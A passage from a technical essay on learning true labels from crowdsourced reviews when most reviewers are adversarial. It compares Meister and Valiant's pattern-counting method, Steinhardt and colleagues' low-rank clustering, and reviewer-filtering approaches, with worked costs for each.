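| 100% | 1.7% | 8,250 |
| 50% | 3.3% | 4,130 |
| 20% | 8.3% | 1,650 |
| 5% | 33% | 410 |

This schedule starts stricter than a constant 5 percent error rate and ends much looser. If every round makes the least possible progress, the schedule needs about half as many draws in total as the constant rate at ε = 0.1, and about a seventh as many at ε = 0.01.

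### How many verified answers the algorithm needs

The number of draws doubles at each level, so a round that reaches the last level takes 2ʳ − 1 times as many draws as its first batch. The total over all rounds grows as 4ʳ log(1/δ)/ε, or roughly as 1/α² when good reviewers never make mistakes.

Since r has to be a whole number, 4ʳ can be up to four times 1/α². For example, when α = 0.05, 1/α² is 400, but r is 5, so 4ʳ is 1,024.

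For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives about 47,000 verified answers if its hidden factors are ignored. Following the published procedure step by step gives much larger limits.

| Items per reviewer, r | Required α if p = 0 | First batch | Longest possible round | Rounds, at most | Verified answers, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | above 1/4 | 6,460 | 19,400 | 23 | 450,000 |
| 3 | above 1/8 | 7,120 | 49,800 | 47 | 2.3 million |
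| 4 | above 1/16 | 7,700 | 116,000 | 95 | 11 million |
| 5 | above 1/32 | 8,250 | 256,000 | 191 | 49 million |

For r = 5, the hidden factors multiply the total by about a thousand. A safety margin contributes a factor of ten, dividing the error budget between rounds contributes a factor of six, and requiring every batch to succeed contributes a factor of three. The remaining factor of six arises because there can be 191 rounds rather than 2⁵ = 32.

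Some of this is easy to avoid. The last batch in a full climb is unnecessary if the original constraints are valid. The verified set never has more than r − 1 items, so the subroutine guarantees a share of 1/2ʳ per round, twice what Meister and Valiant assume. These two changes reduce the limit for r = 5 to about 12 million. Errors by good reviewers raise the limit again. With α still at 0.05, the published procedure could need 211 million verified answers at p = 0.1, where r must be 6, and about 1.4 quadrillion at p = 0.4, where r must be 17.

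By comparison, the VC-dimension bound for r = 5 is 2,248 verified answers, regardless of the number of items. Counting the possible labellings gives 567 for a million items. The fast algorithm may therefore need tens of thousands of times as many verified answers as the slow methods.

Few real collections are large enough for such a constant to be useful. *A Dataset for the Validation of Truth Inference Algorithms Suitable for Online Deployment* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) lists 21 public crowdsourcing datasets with between 108 and 98,980 items and a median of 2,040. Sixteen of them have fewer items than the 8,250 draws in the first batch. The paper's own dataset, from a commercial labelling platform run by the Chinese company NetEase, has 999,799 items. If the first guess passed, the algorithm would need verified answers for less than 1 percent of them. In the worst case it could need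 49 times as many answers as there are items, so verifying every item would take less work.

These limits come from a worst-case proof, and a typical run might need far fewer verified answers. A single contradiction is enough to reject a guess, and even a guess that only just exceeds the permitted error rate would contradict about 138 answers in the first batch on average. The algorithm's performance in practice is unknown, since Meister and Valiant report no experiments and there seems to be no public implementation. Meister's website links to code for a 2023 paper on predicting drug responses, but only to the text of *A Data Prism*.

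## How many reviewers are needed

The running times above hold when enough people have reviewed each set of items the algorithm looks up. If bad reviewers can choose their answers after seeing which sets are under review, Meister and Valiant's algorithm needs reviews of every set of r items, which takes on the order of nʳ reviewers. The exponent r is the smallest value that satisfies the condition on α and p, even if each reviewer scores more than r items.

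### Reviewing every set

Suppose there are 1,000 items, each reviewer scores two of them, α = 0.3 and good reviewers never err. On average, 30 percent of the reviewers of a pair are good, which is 0.05 above the cut-off of 25 percent. If only a few people review the pair, the share of good ones may fall below the cut-off by chance, and the bad reviewers can then get the true pattern forbidden. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard tail bound, limits the probability of this to

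e^(−2N × 0.05²)

when N people review the pair.

The algorithm may read any of the 499,500 pairs, so to keep the total failure probability below δ = 0.01, each pair's failure probability has to be below about one in 50 million. This takes about 3,500 reviewers per pair, or 1.8 billion in all. Each item would appear in about 3.5 million reviews.

In general, the margin is τ = α(1 − p)ʳ − 1/2ʳ, and each set needs about

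ln(number of sets / δ) / (2τ²)

reviewers. Halving the margin quadruples this number. With α = 0.26 instead of 0.3, the margin is 0.01, and the same 1,000 items require 44 billion reviewers. With α = 0.05 and five items each, they require about 4 × 10¹⁷.

The total falls quickly if reviewers score more items than necessary, because each review then counts towards many pairs. The table keeps α at 0.3 and assumes that the analyst spreads the reviews evenly.

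| Items each reviewer scores | Pairs per reviewer | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.8 billion |
| 10 | 45 | 39 million |
| 50 | 1,225 | 1.4 million |
| 200 | 19,900 | 89,000 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 3,500 |

Long reviews also reduce the total number of labels, from 3.5 billion in the top row to 3.5 million in the bottom row. Steinhardt and colleagues' clustering method, which needs only about as many reviewers as items, also relies on long reviews.

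### Adversaries who see the assignments

The fast algorithm reads only a tiny share of the sets, but collecting reviews of all of them makes the bad reviewers commit to their answers before the analyst decides which sets to read. Without the unread reviews, the method can fail against an *adaptive adversary*, who chooses false answers after seeing which sets are under review.

Suppose an analyst with α = 0.3 collects reviews of only a small sample of pairs and uses them to guess the labels. A check then shows that item x is true, which is its optimistic value. The analyst asks new reviewers about x paired with every other item, hoping to infer the other labels. The bad reviewers confer and notice that every question involves x, so on each pair they give up a false pattern in which x is false. The analyst then can't infer any other label from x being true.

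Collecting the same reviews in advance would let colluding reviewers identify the items the analyst plans to verify, because only those items would be paired with all the others. The reviewers could then make the guess correct on those items and wrong on many of the rest. If every pair receives the same number of reviews, reviewers cannot tell from the assignments which items the analyst will verify.

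### When the false answers are fixed

Meister and Valiant show that far fewer reviewers are enough under two further assumptions. The analyst can choose which items each reviewer scores, and the bad reviewers' answers about a set do not depend on which other sets are under review. The second assumption is equivalent to assuming a *fixed adversary*, who writes down answers for every possible set before the analyst picks any. The number of reviewers needed then grows almost in proportion to n.

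Near-linear growth can still require a large number of reviewers. With a million items, r = 2, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the fast algorithm reads 51 pairs per item to guess all the labels. If α = 0.3, each of these pairs needs about 4,500 reviewers, or 230 billion in all. Reviewing every pair would take about 3 quadrillion reviewers.

The number of reviewers also depends on whether the analyst collects the reviews before or after the verified answers. If the verified answers come first, the analyst can request only the reviews needed, and the number of reviewers is polynomial in 1/α, 1/ε and log(1/δ). It is exponential in these quantities if the reviews come first, though still almost linear in n. The sets the algorithm needs depend on which checks fail, so in this case Meister and Valiant collect reviews for each of the 2ᵏ possible combinations of k verified answers. With 50 verified answers,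 there are about 10¹⁵ combinations.

For r = 2, the analyst can avoid this problem by deciding in advance which k items to verify. The analyst then only needs reviews of each of these items paired with every other item, about kn pairs, and can obtain the verified answers later. A similar shortcut should work for larger r, because the algorithm only uses sets of at most r − 1 verified items. With k = 50 and r = 3, there are 1,275 such sets. Preparing for all of them would make the number of reviewers grow roughly as kʳ⁻¹ instead of 2ᵏ.

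A newly commissioned survey fits both assumptions reasonably well. The company decides which products each customer rates, and a retiree's opinion of a lamp does not depend on what other customers are rating.

In their 2017 preprint, Meister and Valiant describe a researcher with a large database of medical records who wants to know how common certain conditions are among people with a particular genetic mutation. The records do not show who has the mutation, but the researcher can examine a few people who do. The other patients' records cannot have been written to mislead a study that nobody had planned, so the adversary is fixed. But the researcher cannot choose what each record covers, so the near-linear result does not apply. The existing records must cover every set of r conditions often enough, which is easier if each record covers many conditions.

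Neither assumption is safe on a rating site where firms buy fake reviews, or on a crowdsourcing platform where workers share their assignments. Colluders there can see much of what others are reviewing and adapt to it. Meister and Valiant's guarantee then requires reviews of every set.

### Following chains of implications

When r = 2, an analyst who follows chains of implications needs only about n^(3/2) random pairs, though Meister and Valiant state this without proof. With 10,000 items, that is about a million of the 50 million possible pairs. Each item then appears in about 200 reviewed pairs, so learning its value may directly settle only about 100 labels. But any two items share about four reviewed partners, which can connect the two even if nobody reviewed them together.

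Bad reviewers can block these chains, but doing so reveals other information. Suppose they get FF forbidden on every reviewed pair, so that no reviewed pair can contain two false items. If an item is false, its reviewed partners must then be true, but nothing follows from a partner being true, so every chain stops after one step. With a million random pairs, however, every group of 420 items almost certainly contains at least one reviewed pair. Fewer than 420 of the 10,000 items can therefore be false, and the guess "all true" is wrong on less than 4.2 percent of them.

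### How few sets could be enough

If computing time doesn't matter, a number of sets proportional to n is enough for any fixed r and ε, even against an adaptive adversary. Suppose the analyst draws N random sets of r items, and the bad reviewers see all the sets before choosing which pattern to give up on each one.

1. Take any K labellings that all differ from one another on more than γn items. As in the short proof of the bound on representatives, a random sample of t items distinguishes all of them with probability above one half, where t depends only on K and γ. If K is large enough, the Sauer–Shelah lemma then implies that the sample contains r items on which the K labellings show all 2ʳ patterns.
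2. A single random set of r items therefore shows all 2ʳ patterns with at least some probability c, which does not depend on n.
3. If the analyst draws such a set, its forbidden pattern rules out at least one of the K labellings. All K can satisfy the constraints only if every draw misses these sets, which has probability at most (1 − c)ᴺ.
4. There are at most 2ⁿᴷ ways to choose K labellings. By the union bound, the probability that any such group survives is at most 2ⁿᴷ(1 − c)ᴺ, which is tiny once N exceeds a sufficiently large multiple of n.

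Fewer than K substantially different labellings then satisfy the constraints, so a fixed number of verified answers is enough to select a good one. Meister and Valiant thought it plausible that the number of clusters begins to grow with n once fewer than about n^(r/2) sets have constraints. For r of 3 or more, this argument shows that the number of clusters stays bounded even when far fewer sets have constraints.

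The constants are enormous. For r = 2 and γ = 0.05, the argument requires about 7 million pairs per item, and that many exist only if there are more than 14 million items. Each pair would also need thousands of reviewers. The argument does not provide a fast way to find the surviving labellings.

### The suspected barrier at n^(r/2)

Meister and Valiant doubt that an efficient algorithm exists when fewer than about n^(r/2) sets have constraints. For 1,000 items and r = 4, this is about a million of the 41 billion possible sets of four. They base this on research on random constraint satisfaction problems with a planted assignment, in which the sets are random and each constraint is drawn at random from those the planted assignment satisfies.

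The difficulty depends on how the constraints are drawn. Suppose three items are all true, and the forbidden pattern is equally likely to be any of the seven other true/false patterns. Each item is false in four of those seven, so over many constraints, an item's wrong label appears in forbidden patterns more often than its right one. Basu, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) note in *Solving Random Planted CSPs below the n^(k/2) Threshold* that a simple majority poll then recovers the labels.

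Now suppose that the forbidden pattern is always FTT, TFT, TTF or FFF, with equal probability. Each label is wrong in exactly half of these, and each pair of labels shows all four combinations equally often. Only the three labels together carry information, because the number of wrong ones is always odd. *On the Complexity of Random Satisfiability Problems with Planted Solutions* (Feldman, Perkins and Vempala, 2013) calls the smallest number of labels that jointly carry information the *distribution complexity*. When this number is r, the paper's algorithm recovers the planted assignment from about n^(r/2) log n constraints. The paper also proves a nearly matching lower bound for a broad class of methods called statistical algorithms.

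More computing time can compensate for fewer constraints. Basu and colleagues' algorithm requires about n(n/ℓ)^(r/2 − 1) log n constraints and a running time of n^O(ℓ), where the analyst chooses ℓ. For r = 4, doubling ℓ halves the number of constraints but roughly squares the running time.

The best evidence that this trade-off is close to optimal comes from work on noisy parity equations. Each equation states whether the number of true labels in a random set is odd or even, and some of the equations are wrong. Mao (2026), in *Near Optimal Algorithms for Noisy k-XOR under Low-Degree Heuristic*, explains why n^(r/2) equations is a natural threshold. At about that number, some of the random sets begin to coincide or overlap heavily, so an analyst can combine the noisy equations about them. Mao proves that with fewer equations, no test based on low-degree polynomials can detect the planted assignment.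 Researchers regard such results as a good guide to what fast algorithms can do, but the results do not rule out other kinds of algorithm.

One exception is Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations. It needs only slightly more than n parity equations if all of them are correct, and it can also help when errors are rare. *A Short Note on Algorithms For The Noisy k-XOR Problem* (Bangachev, 2026) considers equations with five items each, where the fraction of wrong equations is about n^(−0.7). Slightly more than n^1.9 equations are then enough to detect a planted assignment efficiently, below the supposed threshold of n^2.5. Bangachev describes the complexity of the problem below n^(r/2) equations as still poorly understood.

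This matters for the review problem because valid constraints never forbid the truth. If the forbidden patterns all come from one distribution of errors, that distribution can exclude the true pattern and make every group of fewer than r labels look random only if the number of wrong labels is always odd. Gaussian elimination solves that case. Elimination can fail on other distributions, but then some group of r − 1 or fewer labels does not look random, which suggests a barrier nearer n^((r − 1)/2). But bad reviewers need not use a single distribution, so the review problem could still be hard at n^(r/2).

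### Partly random constraint problems

Several papers let an adversary control part of the problem and leave the rest random.

| | What is random | What the adversary chooses | What the algorithm finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feldman and colleagues | Sets and patterns | Planted labelling | Planted labelling |
| Guruswami and colleagues | Patterns | Sets and planted labelling | Labels that satisfy nearly all constraints |
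| Marcussen and colleagues | Which true statements appear | Additional true statements | Planted labelling |
| Anderson and colleagues | Sets | Patterns | Labels that satisfy nearly as many constraints as possible |
| Meister and Valiant | Verified items | Patterns | Nearly all planted labels |

*Efficient Algorithms for Semirandom Planted CSPs at the Refutation Threshold* (Guruswami, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) gives an algorithm that needs about n^(r/2) constraints when an adversary picks the sets but the patterns are random. Bad reviewers, however, can avoid producing random patterns. If the patterns were adversarial too, efficient algorithms would need about nʳ constraints, under a standard assumption in complexity theory. Guruswami and colleagues also point out that their algorithm cannot always recover the planted labels, because the adversary can leave an item out of every set.

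*Certifiable Near-Optimality* (Anderson, Manohar and Xu, 2026) uses a model closer to the review problem, in which the sets are random and the adversary sees them before choosing the patterns. With somewhat more than n^(r/2) constraints, its algorithm finds labels that satisfy nearly as many constraints as possible and produces a certificate that no labelling does much better. The algorithm also tolerates some invalid constraints.

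However, labels that satisfy the constraints may be far from the truth, as in the earlier case where "all true" and "all false" both satisfy every constraint. Adding the verified answers as constraints does not fix this, because the k answers are a negligible share of the constraints, and the algorithm may violate a small share. Kolla, Makarychev and Makarychev (2011), in *How to Play Unique Games against a Semi-Random Adversary*, also aim only to satisfy most constraints. They study pairs of items with many possible labels, where one item's label determines the other's. They vary which step in building the problem is random.

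*Recovering Assignments with One-Sided Noise* (Marcussen, Mossel and Sandon, 2026) recovers the planted labels exactly, without any verified answers. Its constraints are statements that at least one item in a set of r is true. Each correct statement appears with a fixed probability, and the algorithm queries one set at a time. It looks for a small group of items with no statements about any set within it, because the items in such a group are almost certainly all false. Any statement about r − 1 members of this group and one other item then shows that the other item is true. For a million items, half of them true, with r = 3, δ = 0.01 and each correct statement appearing with probability one half, this takes about 4.4 million queries.

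For r of at least 3, the algorithm still works if an adversary adds more correct statements. But bad reviewers in the review problem can also prevent statements from appearing. The statement "at least one of these three items is true" appears only if the reviews forbid the pattern FFF. On every set with a true item, the bad reviewers can keep FFF allowed and let the reviews forbid another false pattern instead. No statements would then appear, and the algorithm would conclude that all the items are false.

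## Clustering reviewers when there are about as many reviewers as items

Counting patterns requires thousands of reviewers to score the same set of items. If a million reviewers each score 100 of a million items, only about 1 percent of the pairs of items have even one reviewer who scored both, so the rule for forbidding patterns can't be applied. Steinhardt and colleagues designed their 2016 method for collections with about as many reviewers as items. It looks for a large group of reviewers who agree. Each reviewer has to score far more items than in Meister and Valiant's approach, but the number still does not grow with n.

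The task is slightly more general than labeling items true or false. Each item has a quality between 0 and 1, and the analyst wants the best βn items, for some chosen share β. True/false labels are the case where every quality is 1 or 0 and β is the share of true items. The method returns βn items whose average quality is at most ε below the best possible. With true/false labels, at most εβn of the returned items are false, and each takes the place of a true item. For β = 0.5, at most εn labels are therefore wrong, as before.

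Good reviewers roughly agree on which items are best, so they form one cluster of αm reviewers. At most 1/α separate clusters of that size can exist. The analyst can therefore rate a few random items personally and choose the cluster that best fits those ratings. These k ratings serve as the verified answers, although they may contain errors as long as they are right on average.

### Reviewers who share no items

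The difficulty is finding the clusters. Two of the million reviewers above share 0.01 items on average, so an analyst can almost never compare them directly.

Comparing reviewers works well when they review more of the same items. Traganitis and Giannakis (2021), in *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing*, cluster reviewers by how often they agree and use one trusted reviewer to identify the honest cluster. In principle, five honest reviewers can be enough for true/false items, however many adversaries there are. But the honest reviewers must follow the Dawid–Skene model, and the adversaries must choose their answers without seeing the honest reviewers' answers.

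Steinhardt and colleagues make neither assumption and instead rely on indirect connections between reviewers. Each of the million reviewers shares an item with about 10,000 others, who share items with many more. To use all these connections at once, they arrange the ratings in a matrix with one row per reviewer and one column per item, and try to fill in the missing entries.

This is possible because the completed matrix has a simple structure. In a matrix with a 1 wherever an item is among a reviewer's favourite βn items and a 0 everywhere else, the rows of all the good reviewers would be identical. This part of the matrix therefore has *rank* one, where the rank is the smallest number of rows from which all the others can be built as weighted sums.

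Recommendation systems often assume that the whole matrix has low rank. *Matrix Completion with Noise* (2009) surveys methods that recover such a matrix from a small sample of its entries, and shows that they tolerate small errors. But *Matrix completion with column manipulation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2011) notes that a single corrupted column can make the standard algorithms arbitrarily inaccurate. In the review problem, bad reviewers may write most of the rows.

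### The optimisation problem

A limit on rank is hard to handle computationally, so the method limits the *nuclear norm* instead. Any matrix is a sum of orthogonal rank-one matrices, whose sizes are its *singular values*. The rank is the number of non-zero singular values, and the nuclear norm is their sum. For example, a block of ones with a rows and b columns has a single non-zero singular value, √(ab), so its nuclear norm is also √(ab).

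Let A be the matrix of ratings, with a 0 for every item that a reviewer did not score. The method finds the matrix M that maximises the sum of AᵢⱼMᵢⱼ over all reviewers i and items j, under three limits:

1. Every entry of M is between 0 and 1.
2. Each row of M adds up to at most βn.
3. The nuclear norm of M is at most (2/(αε))√(αβmn).

Each row of M is a guess at one reviewer's favourite items. The sum is larger when the guesses match the ratings the reviewer gave. Without the third limit, the best M would repeat those ratings and leave the unscored items undetermined. The limit forces reviewers to share patterns, so an item that one reviewer did not score gets its value from other reviewers.

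The third limit must be large enough to allow for the bad reviewers' patterns too. The good reviewers' block of ones has αm rows and βn columns, so its nuclear norm is √(αβmn). If the bad reviewers form further groups of the same size, each with its own favourites, M may have to contain about 1/α such blocks to be certain to include the good reviewers' block. The limit therefore has to be at least 1/α times the norm of one block. The remaining factor of 2/ε comes from the proof. For α = ε = 0.1, the limit is 200 times the norm of the good block.

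### A spammer attack

The limit on row sums is less common in work of this kind, and it blocks a particular attack. Suppose an analyst drops the limit and looks for all items with a quality above one half. The analyst subtracts 1/2 from every rating, so including a well-rated item raises the total and including a badly rated one lowers it. Spammers can then give the highest rating to a random half of the items and the lowest rating to the rest. If few items are truly good, the spammers' rows contain many more high ratings than honest rows do.

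Suppose the good reviewers are 10 percent of all reviewers (α = 0.1) and each likes 5 percent of the items (β = 0.05). The bad reviewers form 60 spam groups, each with 1.5 percent of all reviewers, and each group praises its own random half of the items. In the calculation by Steinhardt and colleagues, which treats all ratings as known, a spam group adds 50 percent more to the objective than the good group does but uses only 22 percent more nuclear norm. The optimisation therefore includes all 60 spam groups before the good one. To include the good group as well, the limit on the nuclear norm would have to be more than 70 times the norm of the good block, and raising the limit also lets in more noise.

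When every row can add up to at most βn, praising half of the items brings no advantage.

### From the matrix to a list of items

The analyst now rates about k random items and scores each row of M by summing the row's entries on those items, weighted by the analyst's ratings. For example, suppose half the items are true and the analyst rates 1,000 items. A row that marks exactly the true items scores about 500, while a row unrelated to the truth scores about 250.

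The method averages the αm rows with the highest scores, without sorting the reviewers into explicit clusters. These rows need not belong to good reviewers, because a liar's row that marks the right items is just as useful. The good reviewers' rows form a set of αm rows with high scores, so the best αm rows must score at least as well.

The average gives each item a number between 0 and 1, and a rounding step turns these numbers into a definite list. Suppose four items have the values 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, which add up to 2. The rounding step lays them end to end on a line, as segments from 0 to 0.9, 0.9 to 1.5, 1.5 to 1.8 and 1.8 to 2. It picks a random starting point between 0 and 1, then selects the items whose segments contain that point and the point one unit further on. A start of 0.4 gives the points 0.4 and 1.4, which select the first two items. A start of 0.7 selects the first and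 third. Each item's chance of selection equals its value, and no item can appear twice, because no segment is longer than 1.

An unlucky start can produce a poor list. The analyst therefore tests the list on a second batch of personal ratings and repeats the rounding if the list does much worse than the average it came from. For β = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, fewer than 370 attempts are enough with 99 percent probability. Every attempt uses the same ratings, so repeating the step takes only computing time. Steinhardt and colleagues use two batches for technical reasons and suggest that one would be enough in practice.

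### Why the good rows come out right

The proof has to show that random noise has little effect on M and that bad reviewers have little influence on the good reviewers' rows.

For the noise, compare A with a cleaned matrix in which each good reviewer's row contains its expected values. The bad reviewers' rows stay as they are, so they contribute nothing to the difference. What remains is the random choice of items and the good reviewers' independent errors. The effect of this noise on the sum that M maximises is at most the largest singular value of the noise times the nuclear norm of M. Independent noise has no consistent direction, so its largest singular value is only about √r when m = n. (To guarantee this, the method removes some assignments from any reviewer or item that by chance has more than 2r.)

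The good reviewers' favourite items contribute about αβrm to the sum. For the noise to stay below a fraction ε of this when m = n, we need

√r × (2/(αε)) × n√(αβ) ≤ ε × αβrn.

Solving for r gives r ≥ 4/(βα³ε⁴), which is the bound that Steinhardt and colleagues prove, up to a constant factor.

The second part of the proof concerns the nuclear norm, which is the only limit that connects the rows. The optimisation might make the good rows less accurate so that the bad rows can use more of the nuclear norm. How far it does this depends on the limit's Lagrange multiplier, which is how much the sum would rise if the limit were one unit higher. The third limit is loose enough to keep this multiplier below εr√(αβm/n). Bad reviewers can therefore reduce the good rows' contribution to the sum by at most a fraction of about 1.4ε, whatever ratings they submit.

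This explains the extra factor of 2/ε in the limit. A looser limit weakens the adversaries but lets in more noise, so reviewers have to score more items. Steinhardt and colleagues do not know whether the factor is necessary. If it were not, the calculation above would require about 1/(βα³ε²) items per reviewer, a hundredth as many at ε = 0.1.

### Harsh and lenient reviewers

Good reviewers do not have to use the rating scale in the same way. The method assumes only that they are *approximately monotonic*, which means that if the analyst considers one item much better than another, good reviewers also rate it higher on average. For any two items x and y, with x at least as good as y, the condition is

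(quality of x − quality of y) ≤ L × (expected rating of x − expected rating of y) + ε₀.

A harsh reviewer who rates every item at half its true quality meets this condition with L = 2 and ε₀ = 0. So does a lenient reviewer whose ratings are always halfway between the true quality and 1. Both put the items in the same order, and the method uses only the order. A positive ε₀ allows reviewers to misjudge items of nearly equal quality. The average quality of the returned items is then at most (L + 1)ε + ε₀ below the best possible.

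With true/false labels and an error rate of p, the expected rating is 1 − p for a true item and p for a false one, so L = 1/(1 − 2p). At p = 0.4, L is 5, and the guaranteed loss is three times what it would be without errors. Reducing ε to a third makes up for this but requires 81 times as many items per reviewer. With α = 0.1, the same error rate raises the minimum in Meister and Valiant's method from 4 items to 13, and the number of reviewers from about n⁴ to about n¹³.

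Shared mistakes remain a problem. If good reviewers usually call a false item true, then on average they rate it at least as highly as some true items. The condition then holds only if ε₀ is so large that the guarantee is meaningless.

### The cost of each method

When there are as many reviewers as items, each reviewer must score about 1/(βα³ε⁴) items and the analyst must rate about 1/(βε²), ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor. If items outnumber reviewers, the number of items each reviewer must score grows in proportion to n/m, because every item needs at least one review.

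For α = ε = 0.1 and β = 0.5, the analyst needs about 200 ratings before these factors, and about 1,000 with the logarithm. This is close to the minimum for any method. But each reviewer has to score 20 million items, even before constants, so the bound is of no use for smaller collections, and in a collection of exactly that size every reviewer would have to score every item.

The method might work with much shorter reviews, since the bound comes from a worst-case proof and the paper reports no experiments. Steinhardt and colleagues hope that the true requirement is about log(1/α)/(min(α, β)ε²), or roughly 2,300 items here. The factor 1/α³ also appears in the later generalisation by Charikar and colleagues.

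With α = 0.1 and no errors, Meister and Valiant's method needs only four items per reviewer, but about n⁴ reviewers. The table compares the two methods for a billion items.

| | Clustering reviewers | Counting patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Items per reviewer | 20 million, before constants | 4 |
| Reviewers | 1 billion | about 10³⁹ |
| Trusted answers | about 1,000, before constants | about 600 with a slow search, up to 11 million with the fast algorithm |
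| Effect of halving α | 8 times as many items per reviewer | 1 more item per reviewer, but roughly n times as many reviewers |

Neither column describes a feasible project. If each reviewer in the second column also scored 20 million items, about 190 billion reviewers would be enough, still far more than in the first column. Meister and Valiant can reduce the growth in the number of reviewers to nearly linear only against a fixed adversary, whereas the clustering method also works against an adaptive one.

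### Can low-rank methods tolerate rarer good reviewers?

At a given accuracy, the clustering bound lets α fall only in proportion to 1/r^(1/3) as each reviewer scores more items, whereas counting patterns lets it fall to 1/2ʳ. Meister and Valiant give a reason to think that no low-rank method can get below α = 1/r, let alone come close to 1/2ʳ.

Their argument starts from the fact that if each reviewer scores at most r items, some matrix of rank r fits the ratings exactly, whatever they are. To see this, assign each item a different number x. Some polynomial in x of degree at most r − 1 passes through all of a given reviewer's ratings, and its values at the other items fill in the rest of that reviewer's row. Every row is then a weighted sum of the r basic rows 1, x, x², …, xʳ⁻¹.

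A matrix of rank r can therefore fit even coin tosses, so a good fit at that rank isn't evidence of anything. A matrix of lower rank can represent fewer than r groups of reviewers with unrelated opinions. But if α is below 1/r, the reviewers can split into r or more groups as large as the good one. Meister and Valiant conclude that it "seems extremely unlikely" that low-rank methods could succeed there.

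This argument is heuristic. The polynomials can take huge values between the ratings they fit, which the first limit on M would exclude. An algorithm also does not have to represent every group to find the good one.

Methods that look only at pairs of items can miss a pattern that shows up across three. Suppose that each reviewer scores three items, that α = 1/4, and that good reviewers never err. The bad reviewers divide evenly into those who get only the first item right, only the second, or only the third. Each item then receives equally many right and wrong labels, and on each pair of items, the four combinations of right and wrong each make up 25 percent of the reviews. The pair counts therefore give no information about the true labels, and neither do the singular values of the rating matrix, which the pair counts determine. Yet the true pattern on all three items makes up 25 percent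 of the reviews, twice the 12.5 percent it would have if all eight patterns were equally common, so Meister and Valiant's rule keeps it.

Similar constructions work at α = 1/8 with seven items per reviewer and at α = 1/12 with eleven. Counting whole patterns works down to α = 1/128 and α = 1/2,048 in these cases, respectively. The example does not rule out low-rank methods that use a larger matrix, such as one with a column for every pair of items, because such a matrix can also record correlations among three or more answers.

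### Few items and few reviewers

Meister and Valiant ask whether one method could combine the advantages of both. Each reviewer would score only a few items, with that number growing like a power of log(1/α). The number of reviewers would be proportional to n, or at least grow much more slowly than nʳ, and the number of verified answers would still not depend on n.

The earlier counting argument shows that constraints on a number of random sets proportional to n contain enough information for this, but it doesn't provide a fast algorithm. The closest recent algorithm for constraints, by Anderson and colleagues, does not guarantee labels close to the true ones. Guruswami and colleagues point out that even when only the sets are adversarial and the errors are random, labellings far from the planted one can satisfy just as many constraints.

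Progress has been clearer on a related problem, linear regression, where the aim is to learn a rule that predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. The data come in batches from different sources, and only a share α of the batches are genuine. Each batch corresponds to a reviewer, and its size corresponds to r. *Efficient List-Decodable Regression using Batches* (Das, Jain and colleagues, 2022) gives a fast algorithm that returns a short list of candidate rules, at least one of them accurate, if each batch has at least about 1/α data points.

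*Batch List-Decodable Linear Regression via Higher Moments* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2025) reduced the batch size to about 1/α^c for any positive constant c. With c = 1/2 and α = 1/10,000, the required size falls from about 10,000 to about 100, ignoring constants. The algorithm achieves this by using statistics that involve many data points jointly instead of two at a time. But it requires stronger assumptions about the genuine data and many more batches, and the number of batches grows rapidly as c shrinks.

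Batches of about log²(1/α) points are also enough, but the running time is then no longer polynomial. Diakonikolas and colleagues give evidence that sizes well below log(1/α) would take even more computation. This is the same scale as the minimum r in the review problem, but regression has a single rule connecting all the data, which arbitrary true/false labels lack. Meister and Valiant's 2018 question about reviews still appears to be open.

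## Testing and removing bad reviewers while learning a general rule

Clustering and pattern counting both work with whatever reviews they are given, but an analyst who can call on reviewers repeatedly can test them and remove those who fail. Awasthi and colleagues do this for a different task, in which the labels follow an unknown rule and the analyst wants a classifier that also works on new items. The company in the student survey, for example, might want to predict from a product's price, size and colour whether students will like it before it goes on sale.

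In *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning, an algorithm sees labelled random examples and must find, with probability at least 1 − δ, a rule that is wrong on at most a fraction ε of new items from the same source. Awasthi and colleagues assume that good reviewers are never wrong. Zeng and Shen allow them to be wrong on each item with probability at most p (η in their paper). In both papers, the bad reviewers can be a large majority.

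### When a majority must be right

Suppose that most reviewers give an item the wrong label. This majority can include all the bad reviewers, who make up a share 1 − α, and the good reviewers who erred, who make up at most pα on average. Its share of all reviewers is therefore at most

1 − α + pα = 1 − (1 − p)α.

With α = 0.2 and p = 0.01, a label must be right if more than 80.2 percent of reviewers agree on it.

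If agreement is lower, the analyst verifies the item and removes everyone who got it wrong. At least 19.8 percent of the reviewers disagreed with the majority, so at least that many leave whichever side was wrong. Only about 1 percent of the good reviewers leave with them, so the good share rises from 20 percent to at least 0.198/0.802, or 24.7 percent.

Bad reviewers can stay in the pool only if they help produce correct labels. The table repeats the calculation, assuming that the analyst asks every reviewer about every tested item.

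| Verified answers so far | Good share, at least | Agreement that guarantees a correct label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | above 80.2% |
| 1 | 24.7% | above 75.6% |
| 2 | 32.3% | above 68.0% |
| 3 | 47.1% | above 53.4% |
| 4 | 87.4% | any majority |

By the same arithmetic, one verified answer is enough when 40 percent of the reviewers are perfect. The test removes at least 40 percent of the pool, all of them bad, so perfect reviewers make up at least two thirds of those who remain.

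The analyst chooses to verify items on which reviewers disagree. Each verified answer therefore exposes many reviewers at once, and the number of verified answers needed does not depend on ε.

### Estimating agreement from a sample

Asking every reviewer is rarely practical, so the algorithm estimates agreement from a random sample. Zeng and Shen accept the majority label only if agreement in the sample is at least 1 − (1 − p)α/4, which is 95 percent in the example. The sample must be large enough to estimate the true agreement to within (1 − p)α/8, or about 2.5 percentage points. By Hoeffding's inequality, this takes about 10,000 reviewers per item if the analyst labels 1,000 items and allows a 1 percent chance of any failure.

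When agreement in the sample falls below 95 percent, the analyst can be sure only that about 2.5 percent of the reviewers are wrong. In the worst case, one verified answer then raises the good share from 20 to 20.3 percent. Later answers raise it by more, but reaching 70 percent, where the algorithm starts to accept every majority answer, can take 40 verified answers. The table's figure of four verified answers is possible only if the analyst knows the exact level of agreement.

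The analyst does not need a fixed group of reviewers. Each new reviewer first answers the items verified so far, and the analyst discards anyone who gets one wrong. A reviewer who passes can label a single new item and leave.

### Keeping the number of labels per item constant

Ten thousand labels per item is expensive, and the number grows with the logarithm of the number of items. Awasthi and colleagues avoid most of this cost by alternating between labeling and learning. They use *boosting*, a method of combining several mediocre rules into a good one. For ε = 0.01, it works as follows:

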